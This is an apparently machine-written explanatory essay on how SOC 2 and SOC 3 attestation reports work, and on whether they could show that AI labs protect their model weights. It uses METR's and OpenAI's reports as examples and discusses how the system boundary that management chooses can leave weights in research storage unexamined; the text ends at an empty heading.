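# SOC 2 reports and SOC 3 summaries as a model for attesting AI labs' security

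## What SOC reports are and why AI labs might use them

In a System and Organization Controls (SOC) report, an independent accounting firm gives its opinion on a company's controls, which are the rules, procedures and technical measures that should keep its systems running and its information safe. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body for US accountants, sets the standards for these reports. Companies that handle other companies' data, such as cloud providers, payroll processors and now AI companies, pay for the reports and show them to their customers.

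A company can have both a SOC 2 report, which is detailed and confidential, and a SOC 3 report, which is a short version that anyone may read. This pair could be useful to AI labs, the companies that train frontier AI models. A lab's model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the lab's permission. Governments, customers and the public therefore have reason to ask whether a lab protects its weights, and the lab's own word is weak evidence. But a full public account of the defences would help thieves by showing them, for example, which employees have access to the weights, which alarms monitor the servers and which of those alarms have failed.

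One solution is for someone to review the details on the public's behalf and publish only their conclusion. Accountants have sold this kind of service on other subjects for decades.

### What an attestation is

An attestation starts with an assertion, which is a statement by the company's management. An independent accountant then examines the matter and gives an opinion on it. Suppose a lab's management writes that only engineers on an approved list can reach the servers that store its model weights, that a manager approves each addition to the list, and that the security team reviews the list every three months. The accounting firm, which neither wrote this statement nor designed the procedure, asks for the list, checks a sample of the additions for managers' approvals, and looks for records of the quarterly reviews. It then gives its opinion on whether management's statement is accurate.

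Management decides which services the examination covers, which subjects it addresses and, if it runs over a period, how long that period is, according to *Expanding Service Organization Controls Reporting* (2011), a Journal of Accountancy article by the chair of the AICPA task force responsible for the criteria. Management also has to confirm in writing that the information it gave the accountant was complete.

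SOC 2 is an attestation engagement, not a certification, despite "what many service organizations advertise", according to the slides for *Panel on SOC 2 and SOC 2+ Assurance Services* (Boritz, Bagranoff and colleagues, 2025). The common phrase "SOC 2 certified" is therefore wrong. For a certificate, such as one under the information security standard ISO 27001, a certifying body checks an organization against a published standard and awards or withholds the certificate. A SOC 2 report has no such pass mark. AICPA's criteria describe what controls should achieve, management chooses the controls, and the accountant gives an opinion on whether those controls meet the criteria. The reader has to decide whether that is enough, because two companies with favourable opinions can defend themselves in very different ways.

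The opinion gives what accountants call reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence. It cannot be absolute because the accountant tests samples and relies on judgement, and because two employees who work together can defeat a control that would stop either of them alone. AICPA's *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* uses the same term for the controls themselves. A SOC 2 examination assesses whether they gave reasonable assurance that the company achieved its "service commitments and system requirements", which are roughly its promises to customers and what its system must do to keep them. A company can therefore receive a favourable opinion and still suffer a break-in.

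### The three reports and the two types

A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial statements. If a firm outsources its payroll, the processor's errors end up in the firm's accounts, so the firm's auditors need evidence about the processor's controls. SOC 1 does not directly address the security of model weights.

A SOC 2 report concerns the security and reliability of the system through which a company serves its customers. AICPA calls the company under examination the service organization, its customers the user entities, and the accounting firm the service auditor. The service auditor measures the controls against AICPA's trust services criteria, which fall into five categories:

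- Security is protection against unauthorized access and damage.
- Availability means that customers can use the system when the company has promised that they can.
- Processing integrity means that the system handles data completely, accurately and on time.
- Confidentiality covers information that the company has undertaken to keep secret.
- Privacy covers personal information, from its collection to its destruction.

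A SOC 2 examination may cover one category or several, so a reader who learns only that a company "has a SOC 2" does not know which categories it covered. The security and confidentiality categories matter most for model weights.

A SOC 3 report covers the same subject matter as a SOC 2 report, but for a general audience. According to *Explaining the 3 faces of SOC* (Bourke, 2016), it describes the system in less detail, omits the auditor's tests and their results, and may circulate freely. The 2011 article in the Journal of Accountancy suggests that a company might want a SOC 3 report if it does not wish to disclose details of its controls, but warns that the report will often lack the detail its readers need. Both points would apply to an AI lab with a secret to protect.

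AICPA restricts the SOC 2 report to named classes of informed readers because, according to the article, readers without knowledge of the subject and of internal control might misunderstand it. The auditor should therefore agree with management on the intended readers. An AI lab would restrict the report to keep its defences from attackers, but for AICPA that is a by-product. Permitted readers include prospective customers, business partners and regulators as well as present customers, provided that they know enough about the system and its risks.

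SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports each come in two types, Type I and Type II (AICPA writes "type 1" and "type 2"). In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether, on one date, the description of the system is accurate and the controls are well designed, meaning that they would meet the criteria if people operated them properly. In a Type II report, the auditor also judges whether the controls operated effectively over a period, and describes the tests and their results. For the invented lab above, a Type I report could show that a sensible approval procedure existed on 30 June, but it would take a Type II report to give evidence that managers had followed it since January.

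### From SAS 70 to the present criteria

SOC reporting grew out of financial statement audits. Boritz and colleagues begin their timeline with a 1974 standard on how electronic data processing affects an auditor's work. Statement on Auditing Standards No. 70 (SAS 70) followed in 1992. Under SAS 70, an accountant reported on the service organization's controls that were relevant to its customers' accounts.

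Outsourcing and cloud computing then changed what customers wanted to know. They cared whether a provider would keep their data safe and its servers running, and SAS 70 dealt with neither. Providers used it anyway, because it was the report that everybody recognized, and customers asked for SAS 70 reports on controls that had nothing to do with financial reporting. AICPA responded by splitting the work. A new attestation standard, SSAE 16, replaced SAS 70 for service auditors, and in 2011 AICPA brought in the SOC framework, with SOC 1 for financial reporting and SOC 2 and SOC 3 for the rest. (The initials then stood for "Service Organization Control".)

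The criteria behind SOC 2 are older than the report. AICPA launched WebTrust, a set of principles for electronic commerce, in 1997, and SysTrust, which dealt with the reliability of systems, in 1999. AICPA and its Canadian counterpart, CICA, then merged the two into a single set, published as *Suitable Trust Services Criteria and Illustrations* (2003).

In 2017, AICPA substantially reworked the criteria as an extension of the COSO framework, a general model of internal control that many American companies use for financial reporting. According to CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* (2019), the new version became compulsory for SOC 2 reports on periods ending on or after 15 December 2018. A limited revision in 2022 changed the points of focus, which are examples that AICPA attaches to each criterion as guidance. The accounting firm EY (2022) told its clients that the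 criteria themselves had not changed. Service auditors in late 2026 therefore still use criteria that AICPA wrote more than five years before the release of ChatGPT.

### The attraction for AI labs

Before SOC 2 existed, a customer who wanted to know about a provider's security usually got a list of frequently asked questions or an inventory of controls from the provider. According to the 2011 article in the Journal of Accountancy, nobody had defined what an adequate description had to contain, providers did not measure their controls against consistent criteria, and there was no recognized way to obtain an independent opinion. A reader of an AI lab's blog post about its security is in much the same position.

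SOC reports address those complaints through institutions that already exist. Only certified public accountants can issue a SOC 2 report, and state boards of accountancy can revoke their licences. Other firms review their work under a peer review programme. AICPA's code of conduct forbids members from disclosing a client's confidential information without consent, so an accountant can look at material that a lab would never give to a journalist or a competitor. A government that wanted independent opinions on the protection of model weights could build on these institutions.

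It is less clear how well the oversight works. The web page for AICPA's *System and Organization Controls* carries a notice about anonymous allegations against a compliance vendor that offers SOC services. AICPA promises action against members if it finds that auditors broke professional standards, worked without a licence or stayed out of peer review, and it says that it refers unlicensed firms to the state boards. These are real sanctions, but AICPA was responding to anonymous allegations, and nothing in the notice indicates that peer review had found the alleged problems first.

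Businesses ask outside providers for SOC reports because, as Bourke explains, a company that sends customer information to a provider stays responsible for it, even if a breach happens on the provider's side. AI labs that sell to businesses get the same request. A lab that has answered it already has an accounting firm that knows the company and staff who are used to collecting evidence. In announcing changes to its attestation standards, AICPA lists cybersecurity and governance among the areas beyond financial statements where clients increasingly want accountants' services.

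There is little evidence that companies with SOC 2 reports are harder to break into. Boritz and colleagues found that academic research on the subject is rare and that articles by practitioners consist mainly of opinion. Their open research questions include the quality of the reports (with "fake reports" in brackets) and the causes of security incidents at companies that held one. For now, the argument for copying the model rests much more on how its institutions fit together than on measured results.

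### The doubt about its purpose

The AICPA designed SOC 2 to reassure customers about a service they use and the data they entrust to it. The auditor therefore judges a company's controls against its commitments to customers, which for an AI lab mostly concern their prompts, their files and the reliability of the service. A thief could copy the weights of a lab's best model without touching any customer's data, and the lab would still have kept those commitments. Outsiders worry about this kind of theft, and the people with the most at stake in it may not be customers.

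The criteria can be applied more broadly than their purpose may suggest. AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria (With Revised Points of Focus – 2022)* (2023) lists among their uses evaluating controls across an entire entity or within one subsidiary or division. Accountants have also applied the criteria to systems that don't store customer records. Verisign's public *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC3)* report for 2017 covers the company's controls over the system that signs internet domain zones. These digital signatures let a computer check that an address lookup is genuine, and anyone who copied the system's secret cryptographic keys could forge them. Protecting those keys is closer to protecting model weights than protecting a customer database is, though a key is a tiny file that can stay locked inside special hardware, while a lab has to load its weights onto many machines to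 serve its users.

AICPA has begun to add AI to its SOC 2 criteria. *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update* (Umesh, 2026) reports on a draft revision with new points of focus on AI governance, model monitoring, prompt manipulation, data poisoning (the planting of harmful examples in training data), disclosure of AI-generated output, management of training data, and automated decisions. AICPA is taking comments until 15 January 2027, and the new criteria, if approved, would apply to engagements that start on or after 31 December 2027. The list does not include theft of model weights, although the ordinary access criteria would cover the weights in any examination that included the systems holding them. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes a separate certification, developed with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that reviews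 the business risk of AI systems and agents rather than weight theft.

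## What the confidential report and the public summary contain

Few SOC 2 reports are public, but METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models for dangerous capabilities, has posted its own. The 40-page *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)* describes METR's evaluation platform as of 1 August 2025. Insight Assurance, an accounting firm, signed it on 16 December 2025. METR is not an AI lab, but labs give it access to unreleased models, so it has to keep information about them confidential.

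The same firm signed a SOC 3 report on OpenAI's API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models. The report covers 1 October to 31 December 2022 and is dated 19 April 2023. The circulating text is a copy reposted outside OpenAI's site, so its wording may differ from the original. In June 2026, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a third-party listing of security credentials, listed a public SOC 3 report as available from OpenAI's portal, but the introduction and announcements on OpenAI's *Trust Portal* contain no reference to one.

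The two documents concern different organizations, and METR's is a Type I report, whereas a SOC 3 report is always based on a Type II examination. Some of the differences between them are therefore not due to secrecy. Two software companies, OneMeta and Iterative, have posted Type II reports that help with the comparison.

### The confidential report

A SOC 2 report opens with a section by the auditor, which takes up only three of the 40 pages in METR's report. In it, Insight Assurance states what it examined, which criteria it used, and what it and METR were each responsible for. It warns that any system of internal control can fail through human error or because someone bypasses it, and then gives its opinion.

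In its opinion, Insight Assurance concludes that METR's description of the platform follows AICPA's description criteria, a separate set of rules on what such a description has to contain. It also concludes that METR had designed its controls suitably to give reasonable assurance that it would achieve its service commitments and system requirements. Both conclusions hold "in all material respects", meaning the auditor found no errors large enough to matter to the intended readers. The conclusion about the controls also depends on two assumptions that Insight Assurance did not test: that the controls operated effectively on 1 August, and that Amazon Web Services (AWS), METR's cloud provider, applied the controls METR relies on it for.

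In a Type II report, the auditor also tests whether the company's controls operated. The examination of OneMeta covered the design of its controls and their "operating effectiveness" from 1 August to 31 October 2024. The auditor therefore assessed whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company's commitments "were achieved", whereas METR's report uses the wording "would be achieved".

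Management's assertion comes next and fills one page. METR's management confirms, to the best of its knowledge and belief, the same conclusions as the auditor, in nearly the same words and on the same date. AICPA's Auditing Standards Board explained in a 2008 draft of the standard for reports on service organizations that the purpose of a written assertion is to make management acknowledge its responsibility for the matters the assertion covers. The board expected auditors to do the same work with or without one.

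The US Government Accountability Office, which audits on behalf of Congress, generally supported the draft but objected to making auditors withdraw or decline to give an opinion if management refused to sign an assertion. GAO (2009) wanted auditors to be free to issue an adverse opinion if they already had enough evidence that the controls did not work. According to GAO (2026), AICPA's latest draft standards still tell the auditor to withdraw, when practicable, if the company that hired it refuses to provide an assertion. An AI lab that expected a bad result could therefore refuse to sign, and outsiders would see no report rather than an adverse opinion.

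The system description takes up 13 pages. It briefly introduces METR and its platform, then lists six principal service commitments, which are the standard for the whole examination. METR commits to limiting users to the information their role requires, detecting intrusions, scanning for weaknesses and testing the platform with simulated attacks, following set procedures after an incident, encrypting customer data, and managing data retention and disposal. None of the six is specific to AI or specifies how capable an attacker the platform should withstand.

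An AI lab would be most reluctant to publish the next pages of the report. In them, METR lists its cloud components, diagrams its network, and names the products it uses for logins, passwords, monitoring and laptop management. It breaks down its staff of about 30 by function. It also sorts its data into four classes. One of these, "collaborator data", includes the performance, identity or even existence of unreleased models. METR says it has protected this data with code names, information silos within teams, short retention and encryption.

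METR also gives a limit of three days for removing a departing employee's access and installing critical security patches, and seven days for installing other patches. Customers can use these figures to compare METR with other providers, but attackers can use them to estimate how long a stolen account or a known flaw will stay useful.

The description also states what the examination covers and excludes, and which safeguards METR leaves to AWS. METR reports that no significant incident had affected its services since the date on which the auditor judged the controls. This matters because readers received the report four and a half months after that date.

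### Controls, tests and results

The last part of METR's report lists METR's controls under each of the 33 criteria in the security category, except one on physical access that METR leaves to AWS. Many of the 144 numbered entries are repeats, leaving about 65 different controls. A sentence about vulnerability scans, for example, appears under eight criteria. AICPA's criteria overlap, so one control can properly serve several of them, but the length of the list is a poor guide to the amount of protection.

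The entries are also less precise than one might expect from a confidential document. For logins, METR requires "a unique username, password, MFA, and/or SSH keys". (MFA is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, and SSH keys are cryptographic files that can replace a password.) Because of the "and/or", both strong and weak login arrangements would fit this description.

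In its public blog post *How we protect confidential information* (2026), METR explains that its central login system accepts only FIDO2, a type of authentication that resists phishing, and that most services also require a device METR has approved in advance. Automated workflows escalate alerts that nobody has resolved within 12 hours. The post has more technical detail on these points than the restricted report, but no accounting firm has signed the post. Like many companies, METR calls its report a "certification" in the post.

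Some entries in the list fit METR awkwardly. One concerns removing data when customers "leave the service", although METR works mostly with research partners. According to the list's introduction, the examination ran "throughout the period August 1, 2025", which is a single day. These phrases suggest that someone adapted a template. Templates are common in standardized reporting, and using one doesn't show that the auditor was careless, but stock wording gives a reader little evidence of how closely anyone examined this platform.

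METR's report is Type I, so it ends with the list of controls. A Type II report also describes how the auditor tested each control and what it found. Like the invented AI lab in the previous section, METR reviews who has access to its systems every three months, and it tracks any changes to completion. A Type II auditor might request the records of two quarterly reviews and check whether METR then removed the access that the reviewers rejected. The auditor would report this procedure and its result, including any exceptions (instances where the control did not operate as described). Without descriptions of the tests, a reader cannot tell whether the auditor inspected system records or merely asked an employee whether the reviews took place.

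### The public summary

The public SOC 3 report is shorter than the SOC 2 report because the auditor and management write less down, but the work behind the two is nearly identical. According to *SOC 2 vs SOC 3 Compliance*, a guide from the accounting firm Withum, the auditor follows the same standards for both and must take the steps for a SOC 2 report before producing a SOC 3 report. AICPA's handbook for auditors, *SOC 2 Reporting on an Examination of Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), covers how to prepare both.

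OpenAI's SOC 3 report consists of the auditor's opinion, management's assertion, a description of the system's boundaries, and the principal service commitments and system requirements. Management asserts that the controls were effective throughout the three months, and Insight Assurance gives its opinion on whether that assertion is fair. In METR's report, the auditor gives its opinion directly on the description and the controls.

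AICPA's standards allow the accountant to report on either a written assertion or the subject matter itself. Both the older version, AICPA's *Attest Engagements* (2016), and the newer one, in Safari Books Online's *AT-C 205 Examination Engagements*, include this choice. In either case the accountant has to obtain reasonable assurance about the subject matter, so an opinion on an assertion does not imply weaker work.

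The loss of the auditor's opinion on management's description of its system is more serious. *SOC 3 Reports* (Colby, 2024) lists this opinion among the things that a SOC 3 report leaves out, along with the tests and their results. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant checks the description against AICPA's description criteria and gives an opinion on it. A SOC 3 reader gets a much shorter account of the system's boundaries, without a separate opinion on how management presented it. That account may be the most important page in the SOC 3 report for someone who wants to know whether the examination covered the servers that hold model weights.

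Colby explains that a SOC 3 report must be based on a Type II examination because it contains so little detail. A public letter giving only a favourable opinion on the design of unnamed controls would be worth very little. The length of the period also matters, because a quarterly access review might happen only once in three months. Colby's firm, Linford & Co, says its SOC 3 audits cover six to twelve months, but OpenAI's covered three, as did the SOC 2 examinations of OneMeta and Iterative.

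The SOC 2 report includes METR's quarterly review in the description of the platform and again in the list of controls, under two criteria. A Type II report would add the auditor's test of the review and the result. A SOC 3 report on the same platform would include METR's general commitment to limit access and management's assertion that its controls, taken together, were effective, but it would not mention the review.

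| Part | SOC 2 report | SOC 3 report |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's opinion | In METR's, on the description and the controls directly | Shorter; in OpenAI's, on management's assertion |
| Management's assertion | Included | Included |
| System description | Full; METR's takes 13 pages, with a network diagram and named products | Short account of the boundaries, with no separate opinion on it |
| Principal service commitments | Included | Included |
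| List of controls | Included; METR's has 144 entries under 33 criteria | Omitted |
| Tests and results | Type II only, so absent from METR's | Omitted, although the auditor carried out the tests |
| Time covered | One date (Type I) or a period (Type II) | Always a period; three months in OpenAI's |
| Intended readers | Named classes of informed readers | Anyone |

The accounting firms Withum and Colby both describe the SOC 3 report as a marketing tool, and Colby adds that SOC 3 reports make up a very small share of all SOC reports. Goodfire, a company that researches the inner workings of AI models, uses the two reports together much as an AI lab might. Anyone can download its SOC 3 report, which *Announcing our SOC 2 Type II Compliance* calls a "public-facing summary of the same audit", but readers have to request the SOC 2 report. Goodfire also announces that its auditor identified no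 exceptions, which readers could not have checked in a SOC 3 report because it omits test results.

### Who may read the confidential report

Insight Assurance ends its part of METR's report with a paragraph headed "Restricted Use". It intends the report for METR's management, organizations that used the platform on 1 August 2025, business partners exposed to risks from the platform, prospective users and partners, the accountants and other practitioners who serve them, and regulators. These readers should understand the service METR provides, how its system interacts with other parties, what internal control can and cannot achieve, how responsibility is divided between METR, its cloud provider and its users, the criteria, and the risks. Nobody else should use the report, which excludes journalists, academics and members of the public who are not on the list, even if they understand internal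 control.

AICPA's reason for the restriction is that uninformed readers might misunderstand the report, but accountants can have other reasons for such a warning. *AU-C 905 Alert That Restricts the Use of the Auditor's Written Communication*, a guide to the parallel rule for financial audits, gives as one reason that the criteria are available only to specified parties. The trust services criteria are public, so this reason does not apply to an ordinary SOC 2 report, but it could apply if a government and the AI labs agreed on secret criteria for protecting model weights.

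The rule restricting reports whose criteria are available only to specified parties may need attention before anyone relies on it. AICPA is revising the general attestation standards behind both kinds of report, including sections 105 and 205, according to Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* (2026). GAO found that a footnote in the draft refers to this requirement, but the paragraphs it cites do not contain it. The new standards would apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 June 2029, so AICPA has time to correct the error.

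A company that wants secrecy needs a contract. The restricted-use paragraph isn't one, because it is only the auditor's statement about who should use its work, and the reader hasn't agreed to it. By contrast, under the terms on Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page for OpenAI, visitors who open OpenAI's documents enter a legally binding agreement for themselves and their employers. Visitors without the authority to do so may not view the documents. OpenAI uses these terms to protect its confidential information, so even an expert in internal control must accept them to get access.

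An AI lab would probably want both the contract and the restricted-use paragraph. The contract would give the lab a claim against a customer who passed the report on. The restricted-use paragraph gives the accounting firm a defense if an outsider relies on the report and later complains, although the strength of that defense would depend on the law and the facts.

### When a company posts the report anyway

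According to the accounting firm Sensiba's article *Why You Can’t Freely Share Your SOC 2 Report*, examples of SOC 2 reports are hard to find through a web search. The reports of METR and OneMeta, and Iterative's *SOC 2 Type 2 Report* (2024), are exceptions. In its 2009 letter, GAO argued that technology allowed service auditors' reports to spread widely whatever restrictions they contained, and that reports prepared under government auditing standards were often open to public inspection and likely to appear on public websites. It wanted auditors to stop stating that use was restricted and instead warn that the report might not suit readers who did not know the nature and scope of the work. Insight Assurance's 2025 paragraph still states that use is restricted.

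Posting the report does not turn it into a SOC 3 report. Insight Assurance's intended readers stay the same, and they do not include outsiders who download the file. The company might also breach its contract with the auditor if that contract limits distribution. Outsiders can still learn from the opinion which platform the auditor examined, on what date and against which criteria.

The posted report also stays online as it gets older. According to a notice in Iterative's report, a company may display AICPA's SOC logo for only twelve months after the report's date unless it has a new report. The auditor's opinion on METR covers one day in August 2025, and METR has had security incidents since. METR (2026) disclosed that in March 2026 an attacker stole a key to publicly available AI models from a researcher's personal cloud server and used credits worth about $600,000. In May, attackers probed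 METR's public systems at length. METR believes that neither incident gave anyone access to sensitive information, and it does not attribute either to the posted report. It suspects that the March attacker found the server by searching recently registered websites.

Because METR posted the full report, outsiders can compare it with these events. The report's system description excludes developer sandboxes and non-production accounts, so the researcher's server was probably not part of the examination. A customer who knew only that METR had a "SOC 2 Type I certification" could not have worked that out.

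## Who draws the system boundary and whether model weights fall inside it

The researcher's server was probably outside METR's examination because METR, rather than its auditor, decided what the examination would cover. An AI lab that commissions a SOC 2 report likewise decides whether the report will cover each place where it keeps its model weights.

### How management defines the system

The AICPA defines a system as the infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data that a company uses for a particular purpose. The system boundary is management's statement of which of these the examination covers. According to KPMG's *SOC2* (2025), a paper for companies that want a report, management settles the scope, including how to treat suppliers, before it engages an auditor.

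AICPA gives management wide latitude in drawing the system boundary. SOC for Supply Chain, a related examination for companies that make or distribute goods, uses the same trust services criteria as SOC 2. The first chapter of AICPA's guide to it, *Introduction and Background* (2020), says management can choose the system behind one product, a production line, or the systems within a single plant, and is responsible for identifying the components and boundaries. An AI lab could in principle choose among similarly varied boundaries, such as its API, its training cluster or one data centre. But a SOC 2 report is meant for a service's customers, so a lab will usually start from the products it sells.

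Companies also have a financial reason to keep the boundary narrow. The accounting firm Sensiba tells clients in *Boundaries of the System*: "The more narrow that boundary, the less security and compliance burden!" CertPro's *How to Define Your SOC 2 Audit Scope*, from another audit firm, warns that if the scope is too narrow, buyers cannot tell whether it includes the systems they rely on, and that if it is too broad, the company pays for work buyers do not value.

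This advice is sensible when the report's readers are the company's customers. An API customer gains little from an examination of the cluster where a lab trains its next model, so the lab would be paying for evidence that mainly helps people who are not its customers. In *Understand the Reality of the SOC 2 Checkbox*, Zeltser credits SOC 2 with standardizing security reports but criticizes it for letting the vendor choose both the boundary and the auditor.

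### What management has to disclose

Once management has chosen a system, it must describe that system under the criteria in AICPA's *2018 SOC 2® Description Criteria* (2025), known as DC section 200. Plante Moran's *AICPA releases new guidelines for SOC 2 reports* (2019) counts nine criteria and highlights two that the earlier rules lacked. One requires the company to disclose its principal service commitments and system requirements, and the other requires it to disclose system incidents.

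METR prepared its description under these criteria. The description covers the platform's components, suppliers and incidents, as well as any trust services criteria that do not apply, any controls that customers must operate (METR says there are none) and significant changes to the system.

Management has to describe the types of data in the system. At an AI lab, these might include model weights, although the lab could class the weights as software instead. Nothing in METR's description suggests that management also has to name the company's most valuable assets or account for every copy of them.

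AICPA's 2022 revision also changed its guidance on the description criteria. According to EY, the guidance now emphasizes that the disclosure of commitments and requirements should give readers a reasonable understanding of the scope, the IT environment and the related controls. It also says that referring to a description published elsewhere is often insufficient. A lab that only pointed readers to its website's security page would probably fall short.

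Management sometimes also has to disclose what it has left out. Under the supply chain guide, if readers might be confused about whether a function is part of the examined system, the description has to clarify which functions are in scope and which are not. If an AI lab applied the same principle to a SOC 2 report and described its system as "our models", readers could easily assume that the examination included the training cluster, so the lab would have to say if it didn't. The lab could probably leave the training cluster unmentioned if it described its system as "our API", because few customers would make that assumption.

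### What the auditor can object to

The auditor has power over the accuracy of the description. According to Unified Compliance, a catalogue of compliance rules that paraphrases AICPA's guide for SOC 2 auditors, a description is not fairly presented if it implies that something exists when it does not, implies that people are performing a control when they are not, or distorts or omits relevant information, even by accident. If the auditor finds that the company has not implemented a control, the auditor may ask management to delete it from the description, according to the same catalogue.

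If management leaves a serious fault in place, the auditor modifies the opinion and explains why. Linford & Co's *Risk of Material Misstatement* lists the faults that this explanation may cover, including controls that do not exist, claims that nobody can evaluate objectively, undisclosed suppliers and undisclosed changes to controls. The list does not include a system that management has defined too narrowly.

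This gap follows from how the auditor checks for omissions. As Unified Compliance paraphrases the guide, the auditor should determine whether the description includes all the major parts of the system "that are in the scope of the engagement". The auditor therefore measures completeness against a scope management has already set. If a lab chose its API as the system, the auditor would object to leaving out the servers that run the model, because the API cannot work without them. The auditor could not object on that ground if the lab left out the storage where its researchers keep experimental copies of the same model, because the API works without that storage.

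An auditor who thought a boundary would mislead readers could still press management to explain it, or turn down the work. But an outsider would find it hard to complain afterwards. According to the standard text of the auditor's section in METR's report, management prepares the description for the common needs of a broad range of readers, so it may omit aspects of the system that a particular reader considers important. METR was also responsible for identifying the risks to its service commitments. At an AI lab whose commitments concern customers' data, management might never have to list the theft of weights among those risks.

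### The boundary in METR's report

METR's overview of its services lists what falls inside the system boundary: the endpoints that receive requests, the machines that run evaluations, several data stores, a web page for viewing results, and a proxy called Middleman, through which the platform sends requests to AI models. METR also includes the software that deploys new code to production, the management of passwords and keys, and the alerting system. It excludes sandboxes where developers try things out and all non-production accounts.

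Under "Boundaries of the System", METR gives a general rule that the boundary includes whatever is necessary for the service and "directly" supports it, and excludes whatever supports it indirectly. The boundary also excludes the data centres of METR's cloud provider.

This rule is hard to apply precisely. METR's list of the platform's primary software includes Slack, which staff use for internal messages, and Checkr, which runs background checks on new employees. Neither seems to support running evaluations more directly than a sandbox where an engineer tests the next version of the platform. A reader can rely on the named inclusions and exclusions but would have to ask METR about everything else.

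The line between production and non-production systems is reasonable for METR, because its partners' secrets should be in production and it develops and tests its software in a logically separate environment. The same line would work badly for an AI lab. Software companies keep customers' data out of their development environments so that engineers can experiment without putting anything valuable at risk. But an AI lab creates its models in the development environment, which contains the weights long before any customer can use them.

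A boundary around a named platform can also go out of date. METR discloses that after the examination date it moved its main internal work from an older system, Vivaria, to Inspect Action, the platform named in the report's title. METR's boundary already covered the new platform and included a Vivaria database, but a lab that replaced its internal tools between two reports could move weights from an examined system to an unexamined one.

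### The boundary in OpenAI's public documents

The SOC 3 report on OpenAI for late 2022 calls the system it covers "OpenAI API". It defines customer data but not model weights, although the API needed the weights to answer requests.

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a public table dated 28 July 2026, is more recent. Its section on enterprise products lists eight products against three audit programmes: SOC 2 Type II, ISO 27001 and the privacy standard ISO 27701. Six are in scope for all three: ChatGPT Enterprise, the versions of ChatGPT for education, healthcare and teachers, the API Platform, and the coding assistant Codex. ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, are each in scope for two. OpenAI lists no training cluster, research environment or store of weights.

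The table shows only that OpenAI publicly claims SOC 2 coverage for products and makes no such claim there for training or research. OpenAI defines a product as in scope when the controls assessed under a programme cover it. Because the table is a product guide for buyers, a training cluster would not appear in it even if the auditor had examined one thoroughly.

The product names also give little indication of which servers the examination covers. OpenAI's table has no row for the consumer versions of ChatGPT. The examination would still cover the copies of the weights that serve consumers if their requests go to the same servers as those of businesses, but it might not if OpenAI runs separate servers for consumers. Customers of the government version of the API use a designated government endpoint, and OpenAI lists that product under two US government programmes, FedRAMP and TX-RAMP, instead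 of SOC 2. Any separate servers behind that endpoint would hold more copies of the weights.

### Where copies of the weights might sit

A hypothetical AI lab trains a model, tests it, sells access through an API, lets a cloud company resell that access, and invites an independent organization to test the model. The lab's SOC 2 report covers the API, and its management excludes non-production systems, as METR does. The table below traces the weights from training onwards.

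| Where the weights are | Why a copy is there | Would the boundary reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The cluster regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights so far, in case a machine fails | Probably not |
| Research storage | Researchers compare versions of the model and build new ones from them | Probably not |
| Internal evaluation | A team tests the model for dangerous capabilities before release | Probably not, unless the team uses the production servers |
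| Serving fleet | The servers load the weights to answer customers' requests | Yes |
| Partner's cloud | The cloud company runs the model for its own customers | Uncertain; it may belong only in the cloud company's report |
| Outside evaluator | The evaluator needs to test the model | Probably not, if the lab hands over a copy; if the evaluator only sends requests, there is no copy to reach |

The lab has less freedom to exclude the serving fleet from the system boundary than the other places that hold weights. According to Linford & Co, the description should cover the system's inputs, processing and outputs. For an API, customers' prompts are the inputs, the model's answers are the outputs, and the servers use the weights to do the processing. Management could avoid the word "weights" in the description, but it could hardly exclude the servers that hold the weights.

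The boundary might also include only part of the process of releasing a new model. METR includes the software that moves changes into production, where someone other than the person who made a change must approve it. If the invented lab did the same, its auditor might check who approved the transfer of the weights to the serving fleet, but would not necessarily look at the research storage the file came from or who else could have copied it there. Yet the file in storage is identical to the one on the servers, and a checkpoint from the last days of training is nearly as useful to a thief.

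Some organizations can work with a model without a copy of its weights. METR's platform connects to the major AI providers through its proxy, and METR controls which users can access each tier of models. METR's examples of collaborator data include facts about unreleased models, but not their weights. An evaluator that works this way could leak confidential information about a model, but not its weights. If a lab sends weights to an evaluator, for instance for research on the model's inner workings, the protection of those weights depends on the evaluator's systems, and the lab's report may contain nothing about those systems.

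### Shared controls and the least protected copy

A product-based examination may still protect more than the serving fleet, because employees often use one account and one laptop for all their work, and many controls apply to the whole company. METR, for example, runs background checks on new employees, has them sign confidentiality agreements, manages their devices centrally and prevents them from disabling anti-malware software. If a lab's researchers and production engineers are subject to the same controls, an auditor who finds that these controls work has also learned something about the safety of research storage. EY reports that AICPA's 2022 guidance similarly encourages companies to consider access controls across the system's whole architecture, including accounts used by contractors, vendors and software.

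A company may operate a shared control everywhere but promise it only inside the boundary. METR's three-day limit for removing a departing employee's access applies to "all in scope systems", and its commitment on simulated attacks covers the production environment. Under similar wording, a lab could close a departing engineer's account on its production servers the same afternoon and satisfy the auditor, yet leave the engineer's login to research storage outside the boundary open for months.

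The choice of system boundary matters because a thief needs only one copy of the weights. As an invented example, suppose that each year thieves have a 1% chance of copying the weights from the serving fleet and an independent 10% chance of copying them from research storage. Their chance of getting at least one copy is then 10.9% a year. Cutting the serving fleet's risk to a tenth lowers the overall chance only to 10.1%, while doing the same for research storage lowers it to about 2%.

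Nobody outside an AI lab knows which of its copies of the model weights is the least protected. The serving fleet has to accept requests from the internet and may hold the weights on thousands of machines, so examining it addresses a serious risk. But a server only has to load and run the weights, whereas researchers need to open, change and copy them, and strict controls get in their way. The research copies may well be easier to steal. In that case, a government would learn very little about the chance of theft from a favourable SOC 2 opinion on the API, even though the opinion would be accurate.

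### Pressure for a wider boundary

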